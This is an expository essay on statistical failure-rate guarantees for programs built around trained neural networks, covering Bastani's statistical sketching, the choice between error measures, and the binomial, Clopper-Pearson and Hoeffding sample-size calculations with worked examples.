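# Statistical failure-rate guarantees for programs that call neural networks

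## Programs that call neural networks and the guarantee they can carry

A statistical failure-rate guarantee is an upper limit on how often a program goes wrong, together with a level of confidence in that limit. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the program is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Such guarantees matter mostly for programs that call neural networks, because the ordinary ways of showing that software is correct do not work for them. If a sorting routine fails to sort a list, it has a bug that someone can find and fix. But a program that uses an image classifier to find photographs containing a dog will sometimes give a wrong answer even if its own code is correct. The trained model in such a program is a learned component, which the program calls like any other subroutine, using whatever it returns.

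The central method comes from Bastani (2021), *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*. It wraps a program around an already trained network and uses labelled test cases to set the program's few adjustable numbers so that the whole program has a statistical guarantee on its failure rate.

### A program that counts people

One of his examples is a program that counts people in a list of images. Its learned component is a person detector, which takes an image and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the image is more likely to contain a person. Nobody has to assume that a score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten", and the detector may be badly overconfident. The program compares each score with a threshold and adds up the images that pass:

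```
count(images) = number of images with score(image) ≥ ??
```

An image counts once, however many people are in it. The two question marks are a hole, a value that the programmer leaves blank for an algorithm to fill in. A program with holes is a sketch. The idea comes from a style of programming that Solar Lezama describes in *Program sketching*, in which the programmer sets out the strategy in a partial program and leaves the low-level details to the machine. Bastani's version differs only in that it accepts an image when its score is at least 1 − c, so a larger c makes the detector more lenient.

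Bastani's synthesizer can also find the rest of the sketch, so a human doesn't have to write it. It uses a handful of example lists with their correct counts and assumes during the search that the detector is always right. Choosing the number that fills the hole is the hard part, because the real detector makes mistakes.

What counts as a mistake depends on the specification. Suppose undercounting is the dangerous error, as when checking that a building is empty. The specification then requires that the count never fall below the true count. The program meets this requirement whenever the detector accepts every image that contains a person. False alarms only raise the count, which the specification allows.

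In Bastani's view, nobody can in general prove that the detector accepts every such image. A proof needs an exact statement of the claim, and no one has a formula for which grids of pixels show a person. People only have labels, which are judgements about particular images. The claim is also usually false. In his experiments, the image classifier ResNet-152 gets about 88% of its images right, and a network for reading handwritten digits, a far easier job, gets 99.2%. His *Research Statement* likewise says that no robot's detector will catch every obstacle, so the system around it should act more cautiously when the detector is unsure.

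### Two probabilities, ε and δ

If we can't guarantee that a program is correct on every image, we can instead aim for most images. To define "most", suppose the inputs come from a fixed distribution, such as the pictures that a particular set of cameras will take. The failure rate R(P) of a program P is the probability that P breaks its specification on an input from that distribution. The user picks ε (epsilon), the largest failure rate they will accept, and wants R(P) ≤ ε.

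Nobody can compute R(P) exactly, since nobody has the whole distribution. They have a labelled sample: inputs with known right answers, which the network never saw in training and which (an assumption that carries a lot of weight) are independent draws from the same distribution. An algorithm looks at the sample S and fills the hole, which yields a finished program P_S. Now a second thing can go wrong. By bad luck the sample might consist almost entirely of well-lit people facing the camera. The detector scores all of them highly, the algorithm sets a strict threshold, and the finished program misses far more people than it should. No amount of care with the sample in hand rules this out. The best anyone can do is limit the probability of such a sample to some small number δ (delta). The full guarantee is then

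Pr over S [ R(P_S) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

or in words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample, the finished program fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

People often confuse ε and δ, partly because both are so often 0.05. If a thousand teams each collected their own sample and used it to set their own threshold, with ε = δ = 0.05, then on average at least 950 of them would get a counter that undercounts on no more than 5% of lists. The other teams' counters may undercount more often, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much more. No team can tell from its own sample which group it is in. So ε limits how often the program undercounts while it is in use, and δ limits the chance that the sample, drawn before the program was switched on, produced a threshold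 that exceeds that limit. Neither number is the probability that a particular answer is right.

The distinction between ε and δ goes back to the start of the theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, illustrates it with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough for the types seen to make up at least 99% of the urn, with probability above 99%. For ten types that is a little over 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The result cannot be certain, because an unrepresentative sample is always possible. The share of the urn that the sample is allowed to miss is now written ε, and the chance of a sample that misses more is written δ. Both are 1% in this example. Valiant used the single parameter h for both to keep his statements short, and remarked that two independent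 parameters would be more precise.

ε and δ also differ in how much data they require. In the standard theory, the number of labelled examples grows like log(1/δ)/ε, so cutting ε from 5% to 0.5% takes roughly ten times as much data, while the same cut in δ takes less than twice as much. Bastani saw this in his experiments, where ε had the largest effect on performance and δ had almost none. It therefore makes sense to set δ strictly and choose ε carefully. The example in his introduction of an autonomous car that detects 95% of pedestrians is fine as an illustration of the mathematics, but not as a safety standard.

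### Why the usual bound from learning theory does not help

Statistical learning theory has been proving PAC-style results about trained models for decades, so it is natural to ask why one can't simply apply them to the detector. The typical result looks like this:

L(f̂) ≤ L(f\*) + G(F, n)

Here F is a family of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and f̂ is the one that training on n examples produced. L is the loss, such as the fraction of people a model misses. The model f\* is the best in the family, which training would find with unlimited data. G is a penalty that grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks as n grows.

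Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the theory, so G is already a problem for them. Bastani thinks L(f\*) is the bigger problem, and he seems right. Suppose the best network in the family misses 20% of people. With enough data, G goes to zero and the bound settles at 20%. But nobody would know the figure was 20%, because the theory provides no way to bound L(f\*). It can only establish that the trained detector is nearly as good as the best detector in the family, which may itself be poor.

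You can bound a finished detector's miss rate by running it on fresh labelled images, counting the misses, and doing a short calculation with the binomial distribution. But if the bound is 12% and the user needs 5%, the test doesn't provide a way to lower it. To be sure of meeting the user's requirement, the program needs an adjustable part with at least one setting that is certain to be good enough.

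### The cautious choice

Bastani avoids this problem by using learning theory for a much smaller task. The network is already trained and stays fixed, so the labelled sample is used only to learn the threshold that fills the hole. The family F then contains the possible values of one threshold instead of networks with millions of weights, and a moderate sample is enough to make G small.

The remaining term, L(f\*), is zero because of how the loss is chosen. L measures only whether the program meets its specification, not whether it is useful. With the threshold at zero, the detector accepts every image as a person, so it never misses one and its loss is exactly zero. A threshold with zero loss is therefore known in advance. The inequality becomes L(f̂) ≤ G(F, n), which bounds the failure rate itself.

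A people counter that accepts everything just returns the length of the list, so the algorithm uses this only as a fallback. It first tries to choose the strictest threshold that the sample can support at the given ε and δ. If the sample is too small to support any, the algorithm sets c to infinity, which means accepting everything, and the guarantee still holds but the program is worthless. Bastani compares this with program verification, where no method can in general accept all correct programs and reject all incorrect ones, so designers insist on never accepting an incorrect program and then try to accept as many correct ones as they can.

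The same argument works for other programs, provided that they have a safe answer to fall back on. Most of Bastani's programs may abstain by returning "unknown", and a program that always abstains is never wrong. In his medical case study, a model recommends a low, medium or high dose of the drug warfarin. The specification limits only the two extreme errors, a high dose for a patient who needs a low one and the reverse, so "medium" is always safe. If a specification required the exact number of people and the program could not abstain, there would be no safe threshold to fall back on, and the argument would not work.

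The guarantee can hold even for a bad detector, because it shifts the detector's errors to kinds that the specification doesn't count. If the confidence scores are close to noise, the threshold has to drop until nearly everything passes, and the user gets false alarms or abstentions, which the guarantee doesn't limit. Bastani says that performance is often good in practice, but his results show that this depends heavily on the component. Several programs that do arithmetic on handwritten digits abstained on almost none of their inputs. A program that looks for people near a car, built on an object detector for real-world photographs, abstained on 90% of its inputs, even with ε and δ relaxed to 0.2.

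### From one image to a list

The argument so far covers only a single call to the detector, but the counter calls it once for every image in the list, and each call is another chance to miss someone. To account for all the calls, we use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

If the detector has a 3% chance of failing on one image and a 2% chance of failing on another, the chance that it fails on at least one is at most 5%. The chance is exactly 5% if the two failures never occur together, 4.94% if they are independent, and 3% if the second failure happens only alongside the first. Adding the probabilities never understates the risk, though it can overstate it by counting any overlap twice. The images in a list may well be related. For example, if the detector misses a person in one frame, it is likely to miss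 them again in the next frame from the same camera, so multiplying probabilities as if the frames were independent would give a wrong answer.

For the counter, Bastani assumes that no list is longer than N and allows each call a failure rate of ε/N. With ε = 5% and lists of at most three images, the detector may miss a person at most about 1.7% of the time. For lists of up to a hundred images, the limit drops to 0.05%, so the threshold has to be more lenient.

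He also divides δ by N. The argument doesn't require this for this program, because all the calls share one threshold, which comes from one sample, so there is only one chance for the sample to be misleading. Dividing δ is necessary when a program has several holes, because the sample could be misleading for each of them. His algorithm gives each of m holes a share δ/m.

### Origins

These ideas all predate 2021. In 1984 Valiant set the basic standard by defining learning as producing, with high probability, a program that is nearly right. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, applied similar reasoning to checking systems too complex to analyse directly. They simulated many random runs, tested each one against the property being checked, and accepted a bounded chance of a wrong verdict. They called this verification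 probabilistic in two senses, because both the property and the verdict involve a probability, and they divided the allowed error among the parts of a compound property by the same addition as above. Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha took up this approach, now known as statistical model checking, in papers of 2004 and 2005.

Bastani takes sketching, a technique from programming languages research, from Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 thesis. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, describes a compiler that gives an absolute guarantee that the completed sketch matches its specification. Bastani kept the sketch but replaced that guarantee with a PAC one, so that the program could contain a neural network. (The machine learning conference NeurIPS lists the same work as *PAC Synthesis of Machine Learning Programs*.) He believes he was the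 first to use statistical bounds of this kind to build such programs rather than to check finished ones. He notes, though, that Samuel Drews, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published a method in 2019 for synthesizing programs under probabilistic constraints, which works when the space of candidate programs is simple enough in a technical sense.

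## What counts as a wrong answer

A failure rate is the number of cases a program gets wrong divided by the total number of cases. The same program can have a failure rate of 1% or 100%, depending on what someone chooses to count as wrong and which cases they include.

### All inputs or only the relevant ones

Take the person detector on a single image. Let y\* be 1 if the image really contains a person and 0 if it doesn't. The program should accept every image with a person in it, and Bastani offers two ways to state that it does so with high probability:

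Implication guarantee: Pr [ y\* = 1 ⇒ the program accepts ] ≥ 1 − ε

Conditional guarantee: Pr [ the program accepts | y\* = 1 ] ≥ 1 − ε

The arrow means "implies" and the bar means "given that". An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So under the implication guarantee, an image without a person counts as a success whatever the program does, and ε limits misses as a share of all images. The conditional guarantee leaves out images without people, so ε limits misses as a share of images with people.

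Suppose 1% of images contain a person and the program always answers "no person". It is wrong on 1% of all images, so it meets the implication guarantee at ε = 0.05. But it is wrong on every image that contains a person, so its failure rate under the conditional guarantee is 100%.

If p is the share of inputs that are relevant, the failure rate over all inputs is p times the failure rate over relevant inputs. A conditional guarantee at ε therefore also gives an implication guarantee at ε, but an implication guarantee at ε only limits the failure rate over relevant inputs to ε/p. With p = 1% and ε = 5%, that limit is 500%, so the program could fail on every relevant input and still meet the guarantee. To find 95% of people using the implication guarantee, the user would have to know p and set ε to 0.0005.

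Bastani leaves the choice of guarantee to the user, but suggests the implication guarantee for the overall error rate and the conditional guarantee for the error rate among relevant cases. A promise to detect 95% of pedestrians is a conditional guarantee, and most safety requirements probably are too.

Even then, the user must decide what a single case is. One of Bastani's experiments aims to find 95% of the people in a set of photographs, so each person is a case. The detector returns a list of boxes with a score for each, and the program keeps the boxes whose scores pass a threshold. If the detector overlooks someone entirely, that person has no box or score, and a failure rate computed over the detector's own boxes would omit the worst misses. Bastani adds these people back to the sample with a score of zero. This corrects the count, but no threshold can recover a person who has no box.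 If such people make up more than a fraction ε of the total, no threshold makes this program safe.

He also tests a faster version that first screens whole photographs with a lightweight detector. The screening guarantee is per photograph, so wrongly discarding a photograph of eight people counts as one error, the same as discarding a photograph of one person. He acknowledges that the share of people found could therefore be lower than the guarantee suggests, although it held up well in practice.

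### Wrong answers and abstentions

Programs that can return "unknown" raise a similar problem. For his list-processing programs, Bastani limits the probability that the program gives an answer and the answer is wrong, so an abstention counts as a success. A program that answers 10% of the time therefore has a 5% failure rate, and satisfies ε = 0.05, even if half of its answers are wrong.

Statisticians call the share of inputs that get an answer the coverage, and the error rate among those answers the selective risk. The two measures of error are linked by a simple formula:

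error among answers = (rate of "answered and wrong") ÷ coverage

When a program rarely abstains, its error rate over all inputs is close to its error rate over the answers it gives. Bastani's program for checking whether a photograph contains a person abstained on 5.4% of its inputs and was wrong on 12.4%, which is 13.1% of its answers. His program for finding people near a car abstained on 90% of its inputs and was wrong on 0.3%, or about 3% of its answers. The 3% is ten times the rate over all inputs, but still well below the 20% limit he had set.

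Published figures for language models need the same conversion. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. The newer model therefore made about a third as many errors overall. Counting only the questions each model answered, the error rates are 54% and 76%, which is a much smaller improvement for someone reading an answer.

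Another benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a "hallucination rate" of 81%. These figures are consistent if the 81% is a share of the questions that the model failed to get right. The model would then have answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and about 56% of its answers would be wrong. The two figures can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 120%. The 81% also can't be the error rate among answers, because then at most 19% of the questions could have a right answer.

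Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that once the system has accepted a patient's prediction, the doctor should tell the patient the error rate among answers. They prefer the rate of "answered and wrong", which they call generalized risk, for comparing methods across many thresholds, because it describes the system before anyone knows which predictions it will accept. When they compared 13 ways of computing confidence scores, switching to a metric built on generalized risk substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

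For Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, the choice depends on whether the user has a fixed budget for errors. Suppose a drug company screens 1,000 compounds and limits the rate of "selected and inactive" to 5%. It can then expect at most 50 false leads in total. But if the model selects only 100 compounds, half of them could be false leads. A company that wants most of its selected compounds to be good should limit the error among those selected. (Their limits hold on average, without a separate δ.)

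The error rate among answers is also harder to guarantee. Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so the number of wrong ones never goes up, and it is zero when the program always abstains. But the error rate among the remaining answers can go up. If a program gives ten answers, two wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, the error rate rises from 20% to 40%. With no answers left, the rate is zero divided by zero, which Bai and Jin define as zero.

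Bastani remarks that his synthesizer could limit the error among answers if it used the conditional form. This seems to need more work than he suggests, because whether the program answers depends on the threshold the algorithm is still choosing, unlike whether an image contains a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) had already addressed this problem for a single classifier, with an algorithm that searches for a threshold to keep the error among answers under a target with confidence 1 − δ.

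A limit on the error rate among answers (selective risk) doesn't determine how often the program will answer (coverage). *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that accepts answers to mathematical problems with the help of the proof-checking language Lean. Its guarantee covers only the accepted answers. If the system fails to find a proof, that isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A user can ask for a guarantee on both selective risk and coverage. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the work it reviewed reports or maximizes coverage without guaranteeing it jointly with selective risk, so it builds a requirement that includes both. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also limits selective risk and guarantees a minimum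 coverage in a single statement, with confidence 1 − δ. A weak model may have no threshold that meets both demands, in which case no such guarantee is available.

### Harmless errors and near misses

Many errors do no harm, and a specification can allow them. The people counter's specification, for example, allowed overcounting but not undercounting. For a prediction f of a true number y\*, the usual requirement is |f − y\*| ≤ e, where the tolerance e is the largest error the user will accept. The one-sided requirement y\* − f ≤ e allows the prediction to be too high by any amount but too low by at most e.

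The tolerance e is the largest error the user will overlook, and ε limits how often larger errors occur. Both need to suit the task. Bastani set e to 6 for programs that process lists of up to three handwritten digits. For a sum, which can reach 27, this tolerance is loose but still rules out some wrong answers. For a program that counts how many of the digits are below some value, every count passes, since a count between zero and three can't be wrong by more than three. The failure rate of zero reported for the counting program that reads digits as real numbers is therefore no evidence that it counts well.

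A tolerance also treats all large errors alike. If a hospital accepts predictions of a patient's stay that are within two days of the truth, errors of three days and thirty days each count as one failure. Bai and Jin allow the user to limit the average squared error instead, so larger errors count more.

A small prediction error can become a large one when a program makes a comparison. Predicting 5.1 when the true value is 4.9 is within most tolerances, but it reverses the answer to "is this at most 5?". Bastani's comparison operators therefore return "unknown" when two predicted numbers are too close, and his algorithm uses data to set the minimum gap.

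An answer from one of these programs counts as right if it matches what the same program returns when run on the true labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where a synthesizer chose the wrong program. In a model cascade, an answer may be judged against a larger model's answer instead of a human label.

### The warfarin study

Bastani's medical case study, on warfarin dosing, has a conditional guarantee and errors that differ in importance. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the margin between a useful and a harmful dose as narrow, and complications from wrong doses as one of the most common reasons for emergency room visits. It attributes about a third of the variation in dose to common genetic variants, which is why a model might help.

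The data cover 5,528 patients. Bastani used 1,658 to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (here 100). The model predicts a low, medium or high dose from patient data such as genetic biomarkers. He used another 2,764 to set the thresholds and the remaining 1,106 for testing.

The forest gives each dose a score. The program recommends "low" or "high" only if that dose has the highest score and the score passes the dose's own threshold. Otherwise, it recommends "medium". Each threshold has its own conditional guarantee, with ε = 0.05 by default. The "low" threshold ensures that at most 5% of the patients who need a high dose get a low one, and the "high" threshold ensures that at most 5% of those who need a low dose get a high one.

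He compared the program with the forest alone and with the safe fallback of always recommending "medium", which is wrong for everyone who needs a low or high dose. As ε increased, the program overruled the forest less often, and its accuracy rose until it matched the forest's at ε = 0.06. Raising ε further made no difference, because the program never recommends a low or high dose that the forest didn't choose. Presumably the forest alone made extreme errors at a rate of no more than about 6%, so the thresholds matter only if someone wants a stricter limit. Accuracy also rose quickly as the number of patients used to set the thresholds went from 500 to 1,000, then levelled off when it reached the forest's. These results apply only to patients like those in the sample, and the program no longer passed his check when the patients' ethnicity differed from the sample's.

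The guarantee limits the error rate among patients who need a given dose, but a doctor deciding how far to trust a recommendation needs a limit on how often that recommendation is wrong. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 600 need a low dose, 20 need a high one and the rest need medium. A 5% guarantee allows the program to give a high dose to 30 of the 600. If it also gives a high dose to all 20 patients who need one, and to nobody else, the guarantee holds, but 30 of its 50 high-dose recommendations (60%) are dangerously wrong.

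### What rare cases cost

A conditional guarantee uses only the labelled examples that meet its condition. If 1% of images contain people, a sample of 1,000 has about ten images with people. At ε = δ = 0.05 the algorithm needs at least 59, because a program that misses 5% of people has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 59 such images without a miss. With only ten, the algorithm has to accept everything. The user would need to label about 5,900 images to expect 59 with people. Switching to an implication guarantee with ε = 0.0005 doesn't reduce the labelling, since it needs about 5,990 images.

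Bastani had this problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs under 1,000 labels. He had about 50 usable images per label and needed half of them for testing, which left too few for any single label. He therefore merged labels into broad categories, such as 21 kinds of vehicle under "car". In a version with two models and two thresholds, the share of accepted images that belonged to the category still fell for "car" and "snake". He attributes the drop to a shortage of examples, but "cat" had fewer images than either and he reports no drop for it, so the shortage may not be the whole explanation.

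Estimating the error rate among answers also takes more labelled data when a program seldom answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound that counts only answered cases toward the sample size. If a program answers 10% of 1,000 labelled questions, the bound's 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 if it answers them all. At least when the program is already final, someone can run it first and label only the cases it answers. By contrast, finding the images that contain people usually requires someone to look through every image.

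### Choosing a measure

| Practical question | Rate to limit | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors will get through in total? | Answered and wrong (implication guarantee) | All inputs |
| How many of the people, or of the patients at risk, will the program fail? | Misses among relevant cases (conditional guarantee) | Cases that are truly relevant |
| How far can someone trust an answer once the program has given it? | Error among answers | Answered inputs |
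| How much work will be left for a person or a larger model? | Abstentions | All inputs |

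## Sample sizes for testing one fixed program

Suppose the user has defined failure and has a finished program, with every threshold set. They also have n labelled cases that were not used to build it. The cases are i.i.d., meaning that each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The user runs the program on all n cases and counts the failures. How low must the count be for them to claim a failure rate of at most ε?

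### The exact binomial test

Each case is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability R, the program's unknown failure rate. The number of failures in n cases therefore follows the binomial distribution:

Pr [ at most k failures ] = Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n cases fail. Bastani describes the test in an appendix. The test replaces R with ε, finds the largest k for which the sum is at most δ, and accepts the program if it fails at most k times. If the sum is above δ even for k = 0, the sample is too small and no program can pass.

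The test makes a false claim only when it accepts a program whose failure rate R is above ε. The higher R is, the less likely the program is to have k or fewer failures and pass. We chose k so that a program with R exactly equal to ε passes with probability at most δ, so a program with R above ε passes with probability less than δ. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

With 200 cases and ε = δ = 0.05, k is 4, because a program that fails on exactly 5% of inputs has a 2.6% chance of four or fewer failures and a 6.2% chance of five or fewer. The risk of a false claim is then 2.6%, about half of what the user allowed, because k must be a whole number.

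The same calculation can produce an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a verdict. Given x observed failures, the limit is the failure rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is exactly δ. It is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For three failures in 200 cases, the observed rate is 1.5% and the limit is 3.8%. The test accepts a program exactly when the limit is no greater than ε, so if a tester publishes the limit, readers can apply their own ε.

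Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They sample many replies and have a classifier label each one. The i.i.d. assumption is unusually safe here because the model's own random sampling produces the replies. Their interval is two-sided, with half of the allowed error assigned to each end. After 59 cases without a failure, a two-sided 95% interval reaches 6.1%, while the one-sided 95% limit is just under 5%. The one-sided limit is the better choice for a user who only needs an upper limit, and it equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

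### How many cases a guarantee needs

The smallest test allows no failures at all. A program with failure rate ε gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the user needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ ln(1/(1 − ε))

| Largest failure rate ε | Cases needed, δ = 0.05 | Cases needed, δ = 0.001 | Cases needed with Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 135 | 600 |
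| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1,497,867 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | about 1.5 trillion |

All of these figures assume that the program doesn't fail once.

When ε is small, ln(1/(1 − ε)) is almost equal to ε, so n is about ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 0.05 this is about 3/ε, which is known as the rule of three. A sample with no failures is evidence against a failure rate of ε only if a program with that rate would probably have failed at least once. A program that fails on one input in a thousand, for example, will probably pass a few hundred tests. At δ = 0.05, the sample must be large enough that a program with failure rate ε would be expected to fail about three times, so the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε.

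δ has a much weaker effect on the sample size, because each extra case multiplies a bad program's chance of passing every case by at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, every 45 extra cases cut this chance by a factor of ten. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million therefore raises the sample size from 59 cases to only 270.

The cost of labels can limit what a user can claim. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts. At that price per contract, 59 cases would cost about $230,000, and the 2,995 needed for ε = 0.001 would cost nearly $12 million.

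### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs ten times as many

Many proofs in learning theory use Hoeffding's inequality in place of the exact binomial sum. If a program has failure rate R, the probability that its observed failure rate over n cases falls below R by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). To rule out R = ε after a sample with no failures, we set t = ε, which gives n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 600 cases.

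Both results are correct, but Hoeffding's is much looser here. A program that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 cases without a failure, while Hoeffding's inequality only shows that this chance is at most 74%. The inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must also cover outcomes as variable as a fair coin flip. Failures with a rate of 5% vary far less (their variance is 0.0475, against 0.25 for the coin). The exact chance shrinks roughly like e^(−εn) and Hoeffding's bound like e^(−2ε²n), so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1/(2ε) times as many cases for the same confidence, which is 10 times as many at ε = 0.05 and 500 times as many at ε = 0.001.

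The exact test also needs fewer cases than Hoeffding's inequality when the sample contains failures. Suppose the program fails on 2.5% of the test cases and the user wants to claim a failure rate of at most 5%. The exact test supports that claim with 6 failures in 240 cases, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 2,397 cases at the same observed rate.

Bastani gives this looseness as his reason for using the exact test to check finished programs. He still uses Hoeffding's inequality in another part of his method, where the algorithm fixes a threshold first and then reports an ε for it. After 59 clean cases, Hoeffding's inequality would give an ε of 16%, while the Clopper-Pearson limit, which could also be used here, would give 5%. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful when errors vary in degree, such as a loss between 0 and 1, because the binomial distribution only covers outcomes that are either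 right or wrong.

### Good programs often fail the test

The sample sizes so far limit only the chance of accepting a bad program. A good program can also fail the test, and often does with the smallest samples. A program that fails on 4% of inputs meets a 5% limit, yet it passes the 59-case test only 9% of the time (0.96⁵⁹ = 0.09). A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes only 55% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a program needs a failure rate below 0.18%, about 1/28 of the user's limit.

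Statisticians call the probability that a good program passes the power of the test. More cases increase it, because the test can then tolerate some failures. These tests all have ε = δ = 0.05:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Pass rate if the program fails on 1% | on 2% | on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 11% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 76% | 16% |
| 311 | 9 | over 99% | 90% | 20% |

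A program with a 4% failure rate would need about 3,700 cases to have a 90% chance of passing. The table's 59 cases are therefore enough only for a nearly perfect program. For any other program, it makes sense to estimate the real failure rate from earlier data and choose n based on that estimate.

Bastani saw this in his warfarin study, where he set the dosing program's thresholds with data from 1,000 patients and then checked the finished program with the exact test. The check failed with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 test cases and succeeded with 2,000. According to Bastani, using more data to set the thresholds brings them closer to the limit. This leaves the program less margin, so more test cases are needed to confirm that there is any.

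A rejection, then, doesn't show that a program's failure rate is above 5%. To show that at the same confidence, the user needs enough failures that the count would be surprising if the rate were only 5%. With 59 cases, that means at least seven. With one to six failures, the sample doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 5%.

Drawing another 59 cases after each rejection raises the chance of accepting a bad program. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 4.8% chance of passing each attempt, and a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Adding cases until the result looks good also raises the chance of a wrong acceptance. The user has to fix n and k in advance, or divide δ among the attempts. A repaired program counts as a new program, so its count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based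 Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be a long run without a failure.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure before the sample is drawn. Whatever the program's failure rate, the test has at most a 5% chance of leading to a false claim. The chance that a program which passed is good can be far from 95%.

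Suppose 1,000 programs take the 59-case test for ε = 0.05, and 950 of them fail on 6% of inputs while the other 50 fail on 4%. A program that fails on 6% passes the test with probability 2.6%, so about 25 of the 950 pass. A program that fails on 4% passes with probability 9%, so four or five of the 50 pass. About 85% of the programs that pass are therefore over the limit, even though each program over the limit had less than a 5% chance of passing.

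To get the probability that a particular program is good, the user has to say how likely it was to be good before the test. This is the Bayesian approach. It starts with a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the data. One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After x failures in n cases, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), a standard curve on the interval from 0 to 1. With no failures,

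Pr [ R ≤ ε, given n clean cases ] = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹

so 58 clean cases are enough to say that, with 95% probability, the program fails on at most 5% of inputs. The number is almost the same as before, and the statement is the one most people wanted in the first place.

The Bayesian result depends on the prior. Somebody who knew that the program came from the thousand above would start with a 5% belief that it was good, and passing would raise this only to about 15%. The uniform prior isn't based on any real set of programs, though it looks neutral. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods but accept that subjective priors are controversial and that the best results require knowing the true prior. They also note that the Clopper-Pearson interval is close to a Bayesian one. Its upper limit is what a Bayesian with the uniform prior would get after leaving out one of the program's successes,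 so the exact test needs 59 cases without a failure where the Bayesian needs 58.

I think the choice of limit depends on who has to be convinced. A team deciding whether to use its own program has good reason to include what it already knows, but a regulator or customer who doesn't share the team's beliefs is better served by a limit that holds whatever the failure rate is.

### Error bars on small language-model benchmarks

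The same calculation applies to language model evaluations, which often have few cases. Bowyer and colleagues list a mathematics contest with 15 problems and a benchmark built from 75 data science competitions. If such tasks were i.i.d. draws, a perfect score on 15 tasks would support a failure rate of at most 18%, and a perfect score on 75 would support a rate of at most 3.9%.

The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The standard 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tests. When a model gets every answer right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has zero width, so even ten correct answers would suggest that the model never fails.

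Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies to see how often such intervals miss. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, both came close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too wide.

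That seems right for an error bar on a leaderboard but not for a guarantee, because the paper's 95% is an average over true accuracies drawn from a uniform distribution. (The paper's Bayesian intervals assume the same distribution as their prior, which favours them, though in further simulations with other distributions they still generally did no worse than the usual error bars.) An interval with 95% coverage on average can have lower coverage at the failure rate that matters. For example, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit drops below 5% after 52 cases without a failure, but a program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 6.9% chance of passing all 52, which is more than the 5% risk the user agreed to. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, which keeps their coverage at 95% or more at every failure rate.

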